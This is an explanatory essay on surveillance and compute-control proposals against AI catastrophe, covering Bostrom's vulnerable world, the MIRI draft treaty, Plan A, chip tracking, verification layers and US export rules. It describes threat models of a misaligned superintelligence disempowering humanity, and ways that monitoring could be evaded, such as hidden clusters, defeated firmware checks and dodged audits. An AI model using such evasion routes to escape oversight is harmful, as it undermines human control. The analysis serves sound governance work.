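# Surveillance and control as protection against AI catastrophe, and the danger of the state that enforces them

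## Why surveillance is proposed as protection against AI catastrophe

Some researchers who expect advanced artificial intelligence to lead to catastrophe want governments to control who can build it. Under their proposals, officials would track the specialised computer chips that AI depends on, inspect the data centres that house them, limit AI systems' access to the physical world, and stop anyone who defies these controls, using force as a last resort. The offices, inspectors, devices, laws and forces needed for this would form an enforcement apparatus.

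Critics fear the system of surveillance and control as much as they fear AI, and some fear it more. Officials who can find every large computer and question every researcher can also monitor and stop many activities unrelated to AI, and a government might use these powers to make itself impossible to remove.

The best-known case for running that risk is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that predates ChatGPT. The paper is about dangerous inventions in general, with AI as only one example, so parts of its argument may not apply to AI.

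### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at the level of a skilled human. A superintelligence would far exceed the best humans at all of it. Definitions differ in their details. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2024) emphasizes learning and defines AGI as a system that can quickly learn to match an intelligent person at nearly any intellectual task.

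Developers train such systems with a program that works through enormous quantities of data and adjusts the model's parameters, which can number in the trillions, to improve its outputs. Running the finished model to get answers or actions is called inference. Both take compute, meaning computing power and the chips that supply it. Engineers measure the compute used in a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

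Control is much easier before a model is trained than after. Scher and colleagues point out that once a model exists that can do catastrophic harm merely by running, governments have to police inference as well as training, with more invasive measures. Open-weight models are especially hard to control because their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run or alter a copy, and nobody can recall the copies.

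The underlying fear is that a superintelligence would have goals its makers did not intend. A modern model's behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules, and Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can yet read a model's goals from its parameters or set them directly. A system capable enough to permanently disempower humanity might do so deliberately, to stop people from building rivals to it, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The survey shows that the worry is common among specialists, but it cannot show whether they are right, and the field has no past cases to learn from.

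Even an obedient superintelligence might not be safe. Nielsen thinks the real issue is how much power such a system gives itself or its user, since one that obeyed a dictator or a doomsday cult could do enormous damage.

If one government forbids its own companies to continue developing AI, developers elsewhere can catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably reach the same point within a couple of years. They add that nobody knows how far that point is from superintelligence. The careful developers would have lost their lead to the least careful. Developers can foresee this, so even frightened ones have a reason to continue. The proposals therefore target unauthorised development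 anywhere in the world, and they rely heavily on verification, which lets one party check that another is keeping an agreement without having to trust it.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck, because people don't check whether a technology is a black ball before inventing it and can't un-invent it afterwards.

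Bostrom uses an alternative history of the atomic bomb to show what a black ball might look like. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. He supposes that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had instead found a way to make one from a metal object, some glass and a battery. Szilard could try to keep quiet, but others would soon have the same idea, and to persuade colleagues to stay silent he would have to tell them why. A government could close the physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would speculate about the reason and some would guess right. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but fragments of glass would remain scattered across the landscape for years. What Bostrom calls the optimistic version of this story goes on to include police raids on private homes, paid informers and execution on the spot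 for possession.

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. This threshold is well below extinction, but 15 per cent is more than double the share of the world's population killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined.

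Three features define the semi-anarchic default condition. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone abhors. Second, the world has a limited capacity for global governance, so it cannot reliably solve coordination problems between states when their security is at stake. Third, people have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

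Technology could exploit this condition in several ways, and Bostrom sorts them into four types.

"Easy nukes" is Nick Bostrom's example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes so easy that the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, will cause it. The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If a crude nuclear device took five semi-skilled people a year to build, most cities might remain standing, but a pathogen that took the same effort and could kill billions would probably destroy civilisation within a few years.

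In a Type-2a vulnerability, the danger comes from a few powerful actors with ordinary motives. During the Cold War, each superpower could count on being able to retaliate after an attack, largely because its missile submarines were hard to find. If an invention had made submarines easy to track, whoever struck first might have survived almost unharmed, and mutual fear could have pushed both sides towards war. Bostrom calls this case "safe first strike".

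In a Type-2b vulnerability, the harm comes from millions of people who each have an incentive to do a little damage. Bostrom's example is a "worse global warming", in which the climate is so sensitive to carbon dioxide that the world faces a rise of 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of 3.

The remaining category, Type-0, covers bad luck, where a technology has a hidden danger and even a well-coordinated world would have used it. Bostrom imagines a physics experiment that starts converting the planet into strange matter. He grants that analysis gives this a negligible chance, but notes that analysis can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb test would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one isotope of lithium.

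Of the four possible ways to prevent catastrophe, Bostrom rejects two as general solutions. The first is halting all invention, which he considers unrealistic, and permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He does favour holding back particular dangerous lines of research while protective ones catch up. The second is changing human motives, which would have to be done for nearly everyone. He guesses that even halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause mass destruction if they could, might cut the risk from technologies that make it easy by only 5 or 10 per cent, since for many of these technologies the remaining half would be enough to cause it.

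That leaves preventive policing good enough to stop nearly every attempt by an individual to cause a catastrophe, and global governance strong enough to constrain states. Some vulnerabilities require only one of these. Protecting against a pathogen that any competent student could make would require both, because a single state that didn't monitor its citizens would endanger everybody else.

### The "high-tech panopticon"

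Bostrom illustrates the policing with a system he calls the "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs classify the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. When something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens, and can question the wearer over an audio link or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both machines and humans monitor the officers for abuse. The names are Bostrom's and seem ironic.

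Bostrom calculates that if the cost of such a surveillance system fell to around $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world economic output. Cheaper cameras, storage and computing might one day bring the cost down to that level, though he does not claim that anyone could have built the system for that in 2019. He thinks that at that price it might pay for itself through lower spending on crime.

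Bostrom stops short of recommending the panopticon, though readers often take him to be doing so. He calls the protection that surveillance and global governance would offer "a considerable reason" in their favour, with a weight "roughly proportional" to the probability that his hypothesis is correct. Someone who gives the hypothesis one chance in ten should therefore give the reason about a tenth of the weight it would have if the hypothesis were certain. Bostrom supplies no probability. He regards the question as open and says only that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. He also declines to judge whether the reason outweighs those on the other side. Readers therefore cannot work out from the paper how much surveillance would be justified, although in its opening summary he states flatly that a general defence against easy mass destruction would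 require real-time surveillance of the whole world.

He lists several severe risks himself. Better tools of social control could protect despots from rebellion. Followers of a dominant ideology, or simply an intolerant majority, could impose their views on every part of life once people with unpopular beliefs could no longer stay anonymous. People who assume that everything they say is on the record may become guarded and conventional. A world government would be a single point of failure. If a pernicious ideology or special interest ever captured it, political progress might end, because the incumbents would never have to allow an experiment that could expose their failings. Such a government would also be more distant from the people it ruled than any national one, and might seem less legitimate or drift away from the public interest.

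Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build a surveillance system after a black ball comes into view. States negotiated for decades over nuclear weapons, a danger that all sides acknowledged, and achieved only limited disarmament, while a discovery in biology might leave only days or hours to act. He considers building the system early and leaving it mostly switched off, but admits that this risks what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

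### Where AI fits

Training a frontier AI model takes thousands of expensive chips, which few organisations have. Bostrom therefore groups a race to superintelligence with the "safe first strike" cases, as dangers that come from powerful actors with strong incentives. A leading developer may have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to a rival willing to take greater risks.

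Bostrom draws a close parallel with the atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but further calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead left a 1 per cent chance of ending all life on Earth, and that ten more years of study would have settled the matter. The Manhattan Project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler might not wait, and Bostrom thinks they might have gone ahead with the test.

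He is unsure that watching citizens helps at all against dangers of this kind. Stronger control at home could even make conflict between states worse, as efficient taxation and conscription did in the past. But surveillance might make treaties between states easier to verify, and the main AI proposals would use it for this purpose. Inspectors would monitor chips and data centres, and people would not have to wear tags around their necks.

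This reassurance weakens as training takes less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year as methods improve. At that rate, a model that takes ten thousand chips to train today would take about forty in five years and one or two in eight years. AI would then look much more like easy nukes, and the case for watching individuals would return.

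### Objections to the argument

Very few people want to destroy civilisation, and those who do have had little success. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons, but neither came anywhere near devastating civilisation. Mass destruction may be harder than it seems in theory, the people drawn to it may tend to be incompetent, or ordinary policing may already work better than pessimists suppose. Any of these explanations would weaken the case for watching everybody.

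Bostrom replies that more than one person in a million plausibly belongs to the undeterrable residual, which is over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. But these people are dangerous only if they also have the means, so his reply applies to technologies as easy as the ones he imagines but much less to harder ones. The objection doesn't apply to AI in the scenario that worries Scher and colleagues most, because nobody in it has to want a catastrophe. Companies and governments seeking money or security build a system that they wrongly believe they can control.

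A more damaging objection is that a surveillance state could itself cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. No government has killed that many, but several of the worst death tolls in history came from states that killed people inside their own borders, and none of those states could watch everyone. A world government that had to hold down a large and resentful minority would have both the motive and the tools for mass killing. It would also need dangerous technology of its own. Bostrom allows that a global authority might keep a nuclear arsenal in reserve, and his panopticon uses AI to watch all of humanity.

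The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that surveillance might enlarge the group it is meant to contain. He argues that people join the apocalyptic residual because of their experiences, and that living under totalitarian rule is one such experience. He names the effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a young scientist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel can make such a path believable but can't show how many people would take it, so the size of the effect is unknown. Ćirković seems right about its direction, though, and Bostrom's argument leaves it out.

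A government may also have a power and fail to use it well. Bostrom writes that with effective global governance a "safe first strike" problem becomes trivial to solve, because the authority simply forbids the destructive use. But existing states have ample power to end wasteful farm subsidies or charge drivers for congestion, and they mostly do neither because organised interests prevent it. Bostrom's defenders can reply that "effective" already means well directed as well as strong, but then the argument assumes good direction, which is the hardest part to achieve.

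Other critics accept that some technologies may be black balls, but would rather defend against them with new technology than with policing. Cheap vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems would protect people from an engineered plague without reducing their privacy. On this view, faster progress can be safer because it shortens the time between a dangerous technology and the defense against it.

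Defences are hard to deploy because an attacker may need to succeed only once, in one place, while a defence has to reach nearly everyone and keep working. Nielsen thinks science will probably one day find what he calls "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, inexpensive instructions that a small group could use to do catastrophic damage. Some could be "dominant", which means that no defence stops them and the only protection is never to develop them. He admits that this is an intuition, which comes more easily to physicists than to economists, and that a full argument for it would be very hard to write down. Scher and colleagues argue that it may eventually be possible to harden all critical computer systems against attack, but that AI systems able to attack them will probably arrive before that work is finished.

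Bostrom counts a technology as a "black ball" only if it makes devastation extremely likely by default, so a plague that ordinary medicine can handle does not qualify. The remaining disagreement is over whether any technology meets this definition, and nobody can prove that from past events.

Ćirković objects to comparing invention to drawing from an urn, because technologies grow out of one another in a partly predictable order. He proposes mapping that order ahead of time so that governments know which branches of technology to leave alone. The idea suits AI better than most fields because developers announce that they are trying to build superintelligence, but they have no way to tell how close they are. Scher and colleagues note that the field has no reliable method for predicting when a system will acquire a dangerous ability, and they conclude that limits should start low.

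### From thought experiment to draft treaty

The idea of a single authority that holds back dangerous technology has a longer history. Bostrom had earlier coined the term "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than people and linked to worldwide surveillance, which would delay superintelligence until humanity understood it better. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy included regulation and mass surveillance in their 2015 survey of possible responses to the risk from AGI. Unlike Goertzel's scheme, which would have left enforcement to a machine, the two most developed recent plans leave it to governments.

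One proposal is a draft treaty, the MIRI agreement, that four members of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers can build it safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of their estimate for DeepSeek-R1, and restricts research that would make AI more capable. People could keep using existing models. Monitoring chips would reveal violations, and violators would face sanctions or stronger measures. The team concedes that its plan sacrifices the American lead and some of AI's benefits. It also concedes that the plan opens some paths to authoritarian rule, but judges that the current race opens more.

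The other is Plan A, the scenario at the centre of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. The group's earlier forecast, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, with a subtitle that calls it the least bad plan the group knows of. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act in time to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the deal as a verified ban on runaway "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, followed by a cautious decade for making AI safe and spreading its power widely. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes a joint regulatory regime as the linchpin. Plan A would slow AI development and subject it to inspection, whereas the MIRI agreement would halt it.

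Some readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the plan was too mild, because researchers could still discover and publish a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware. Others replied that the plan does try to slow such discoveries. One defender warned that a ban on sharing ideas would leave the public less able to judge whether AI systems were safe.

Neither Washington nor Beijing had adopted either plan. Scher and colleagues judged that as of mid-2025 the two governments were not worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt, so they added a staged version that begins with transparency and confidence-building. A year later Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the world was still on course for a "really scary status quo", in which changes that ought to take a decade would happen in a single year.

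Fear of AI catastrophe alone may not bring governments to a deal. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on. Two governments can sincerely believe in the danger and still disagree about who keeps the technological lead, who sets the thresholds and who gets to inspect facilities with military links.

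Bostrom expected the public to support drastic measures soon after a few spectacular disasters, and perhaps never without them. Advocates of control over AI see a risk in waiting that long. Scher and colleagues warn that every year of delay puts more chips in more places and makes it more likely that some state has begun its own secret project.

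## How AI chips would be tracked and their use checked

Chips are the easiest part of AI for a government to count because they are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones. The MIRI agreement and Plan A therefore both call for locating the chips first and then checking how their owners use them.

### How much computing the MIRI agreement would allow

The MIRI agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which inspectors would monitor, but not for smaller runs. The agreement would also ban further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues think governments can stop anyone from making large changes to these models, even open-weight ones, which nobody can withdraw after release.

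People could evade these limits by training models on chips that inspectors did not know about, so the agreement also restricts hardware. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one group would have to keep them at a declared and monitored site. Chips in separate buildings count as one group if a fast connection links them or if they work on the same job. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few hobbyists would exceed the threshold.

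The hardware limit makes a banned run too slow. An H100 can in theory do about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second with 16-bit numbers, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, sixteen of them do 6.4 × 10¹⁵ per second and reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP takes them about five years.

Scher and colleagues assume, more pessimistically, that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which doubles an H100's speed, and run at half their maximum rate. The same sixteen chips would then need 7.3 days for the smaller training run and two years for the larger, banned one. They call a banned run at that pace "somewhat impractical", though a patient group might accept a two-year wait under a ban that could last for decades. Larger hidden clusters would be much faster, and they come first in the timetable.

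| H100s working together | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | When authorities should have registered the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |

The treaty text gives governments 120 days to register every group of chips above the limit, but the timetable allows two years for groups of between 16 and 100 chips. By the same arithmetic, 90 H100s would reach the banned level in about 130 days, long before the search for groups of that size had to end.

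### From the factory to the buyer

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a few plants could therefore count most new chips.

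Under the MIRI agreement, the count of AI chips would begin when factories make the processor and memory, and continue through testing, packaging and assembly into servers. The same plants make phone chips, but inspectors could tell the two apart because AI chips have far more high-bandwidth memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's council, at first the United States and China, could also cap yearly production to prevent any country from stockpiling chips and then withdrawing.

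Chip-making machines would face stricter rules than chips, because a chip is useful for a few years while a factory can make new ones for much longer. Member states could normally expect approval to sell chips to one another, but every sale of chip-making equipment would need the council's unanimous consent. Non-members would normally be unable to buy either chips or the equipment to make them.

How well this control point works depends on China's cooperation. China has its own chip designers and factories, including Huawei and SMIC, and export controls on Western companies can't be used to count the chips made there. In theory, both plans solve this by making China a partner, with inspectors from each country in the other's plants.

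Each government would give the treaty's technical body a register of every covered cluster, with its location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Governments would update their registers at least every 90 days. Moving chips to a new site or owner would require 14 days' notice and approval in advance, and inspectors could watch the move. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors certified its destruction, so nobody could falsely report working chips as scrap.

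Owners would keep their property, and large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips to larger monitored sites and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Chips bought a few at a time are harder to track. The agreement calls only for "reasonable efforts" by governments to monitor such sales, and it relies partly on whistleblowers to report anyone who builds a hidden cluster from these chips.

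### Finding the chips already in use

Millions of advanced chips were made before any of these rules existed. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They are responding to some people's argument that there is little point in tracking down the old chips because new production will soon far outnumber them.

The biggest sites are easy to find. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100s has a large footprint, its own electrical substation and a heat signature that satellites can detect. Officials could also visit other places that use a lot of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, to check that they are not hidden data centres. Satellites help much less with clusters of about 1,000 chips, so the authorities would depend on compulsory declarations, sales records, inspections and interviews with the technicians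 who build data centres. The team expects clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

Plan A also relies on this kind of search. The American and Chinese governments would move nearly all chips to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each side's auditors could check the other's work. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. *Introducing Plan A* outlines the reasoning: most chips sit in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and customer records from Nvidia, TSMC and other companies would lead investigators to the rest. The detailed case is in a supplement on covert projects.

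The estimate is a forecast about a search that nobody has yet carried out, and the percentage alone does not show how dangerous the missing chips would be. For every million H100-equivalents in the world, the missing 1.5 per cent would be 15,000. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 15,000 H100s in one cluster could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 19 hours. The MIRI agreement could not tolerate such a leak, since it bans runs that this cluster could complete in a day. Plan A can tolerate it because the project calculates that a government that hid 1.5 per cent of its compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage, and the plan is meant to finish its main work before then.

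### Checking that a chip has not moved

Once a chip has a registered address, a location check can test whether it is still there. Software on the server exchanges signals with a computer at a known position and measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from that computer. A slow reply is weaker evidence of the chip's location, because a busy network also causes delay. Nvidia's version of the technique can estimate the country where a chip is running, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

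Nvidia offers it as part of Fleet Intelligence, a free service for managing data centres. Customers install an open-source program that reads data from their servers and sends it to Nvidia's cloud. The two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, can also supply cryptographic proof that their components are genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, works with the service but lacks this feature.

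The first version was optional, and Jacobs judged in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to take part. The software also cannot switch a chip off. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that in early November 2026 Nvidia began requiring the software for Southeast Asian cloud providers that wanted official partner status. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

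Fleet Intelligence now covers more than 100,000 chips. That number shows how widely customers have installed the software, but not how well it keeps chips from going missing, since an honest owner's chips were never likely to. Nvidia says it will also inspect customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply, said when the requirement takes effect, or explained exactly how it will verify locations during an audit.

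Stronger versions would build the check into the chip's firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware. Scher and colleagues think this would be useful against private groups but not against a determined state, which could probably defeat the security of today's chips. Owners could also refuse the firmware update, so the team suggests bundling it with essential security fixes.

A location check also does not show who is using the chip or what they are using it for. A company in one country can rent computing power in another without importing any hardware, and the owner of a correctly registered chip can still use it for a forbidden training run.

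### Telling training from inference

Training requires chips to exchange far more data with one another than inference does, at least with the methods of 2025. If inspectors fitted slow cables between the machines, the chips could still run models that answer users' questions, but they would be too poorly connected to train a large model.

Inspectors would combine this with other checks, such as asking the operator to declare every job, rerunning a few to see whether the results match, and comparing the site's electricity use and heat with the levels expected from those jobs. If no combination of checks gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors, although Scher and colleagues admit that other members might find this unfair.

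Before a training run above 10²² FLOP, the developer would hand over the training code, give officials supervised access to the data and estimate the total computation. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, would check that the code used only techniques from an approved list, and both would have to approve the run in writing. During training, officials could demand copies of the model and order a pause if it showed worrying abilities.

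Inference is harder to police than training, because it is much easier to tell that someone is creating a new model than that an existing one isn't being used for dangerous research. Scher and colleagues thought this problem manageable because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That judgement is now more than a year old, and they warned that monitoring would become harder, or even impossible, as models improved.

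### Six layers of verification

The most systematic account of these techniques is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues at RAND and elsewhere, who reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts. They divide verification into two tasks: confirming that declared uses of compute are what the owner claims, and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. They describe six approaches, or layers, and argue that each could verify compliance by itself if governments developed it fully.

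The first layer of checking is on the chip itself. Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved software, and some have Confidential Computing, which protects data while the chip processes it and can help prove what code is running. A chip with such features could keep a trustworthy record of its activity. This would give inspectors a clearer view than any other layer, but each side would have to trust hardware that its rival may have designed or built. Engineers would need a reliable way to compare a scan of a finished chip with its published design, and governments might have to replace chips that failed this check.

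The second layer is network taps, which are devices on the cables between chips that copy the data passing through. Analysts would check that data against the job the operator had declared. Both sides would vet the taps beforehand. Technicians could add some versions to existing data centres, but the strongest would need new hardware next to the chips. Researchers have yet to develop a dependable way to prove from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job. The traffic may also contain trade secrets or users' conversations, so the analysis would take place on a small, physically secured cluster that both sides trusted.

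The third layer uses analogue sensors, such as power meters, to check whether the declared jobs account for all of a data centre's computation. If the readings imply 100 units of computation and the declared jobs add up to only 80, the operator would have to account for the other 20. Inspectors would also rerun parts of the declared jobs on secured chips to check that the operator had described them truthfully. The method needs accurate estimates of how efficiently a given job can run, because an operator could hide undeclared work by exaggerating how much computation the declared jobs wasted. Researchers are still looking for ways to detect data and code designed to fool the reruns.

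The remaining three layers depend on people. Whistleblower programmes would protect and reward staff who report violations. Interviewers would question engineers and look for inconsistencies. Intelligence agencies would use informants, intercepted communications and hacking, as they already do. None of this requires new technology, and one country can gather intelligence without another's permission. But a secret project with a few loyal staff might still go undetected, and other countries may not believe findings that an intelligence agency cannot fully disclose.

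Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as largely independent, so that one can catch what another misses. This is more convincing for the technical layers than for the human ones, because a government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

Only the human layers could start soon. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and they call for funding, pilot schemes and deliberate attempts to break each design. *Introducing Plan A* predicts that monitoring technology for the whitesites will be ready within one or two years. Scher and colleagues instead rely on a 2024 estimate of two to five years for on-chip controls that could resist a state cheating in secret, and they saw no significant progress in the year after its publication. Until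 the technology is ready, they want either inspectors permanently on site or the chips turned off. The United States already keeps two resident federal inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

The working paper also considers only thousands of chips running for months, whereas the MIRI agreement would cover groups as small as 17 chips. Taps, sensors and a trusted cluster for analysis would be a heavy burden for a site that small, which helps explain why the agreement would move small clusters into larger facilities.

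### What the law already requires

American law contains several parts of this system, but Congress and the Commerce Department designed them to keep advanced chips from China and other rivals. The rules don't limit AI training in the United States. According to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, companies need a licence to export advanced AI chips to countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

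The government has loosened and tightened this rule within a single year. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* reported in January 2026 that the Trump administration would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, with officials considering sales case by case and 25 per cent to be paid to the United States. The payment does not show where a chip ends up. By late November, Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under these licences, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

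A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends control from the chips to their use. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company from China or another listed country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s. The rule counts linked data centres as one, much like the MIRI definition of a cluster, but its limit is nearly fifty times higher. At the speeds in the table above, 750 H100s would take about 16 days to exceed the threshold for the MIRI agreement's ban.

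The rule also covers chips that companies have already installed. If a foreign data centre starts renting too much computing power to a restricted customer, it needs a licence even though its hardware hasn't moved, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get one. Suppliers must ask who a data centre's customers are and who owns them, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

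Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt but must file monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister has separately said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

The legal basis for the new rule may be weak. The Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill to give it authority over such services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that the rule appears to expand the department's powers beyond the chips themselves. Nvidia has said it supports legislation to authorise the restrictions explicitly.

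Location checks on advanced chips sent abroad may soon become compulsory. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a method of tracking these chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options: inspections, statements from companies, or signals from the chips. On 3 December 2026, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill. The Act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

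The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad suggests that at least a basic form of tracking is feasible.

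The Act's effect will depend on which option the department chooses. The version that a House committee passed in March counts "periodic" site audits as a sufficient method. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, rightly points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence. Inspections would have to be random or at very short notice. The same version gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and calls only for techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law.

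The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, a separate bill, resembles the whistleblower layer. It would pay informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information, and would require officials to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The Senate has passed the bill and sent it to the House.

### How many chips escape the controls

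Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips, and the available figures measure different things. Scher and colleagues think 100,000 to 1 million H100s have probably reached China illegally, but they give no source. At the price they use, about $31,000 per chip, that many would cost between $3 billion and $31 billion.

Documented cases add up to less. The research group C4ADS examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and traced $13.4 million of restricted Nvidia chips through Southeast Asian trade routes, about the price of 430 H100s. It also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to one Singapore-based company, Megaspeed, though the purchases don't prove smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive says his company has counted every chip it deployed.

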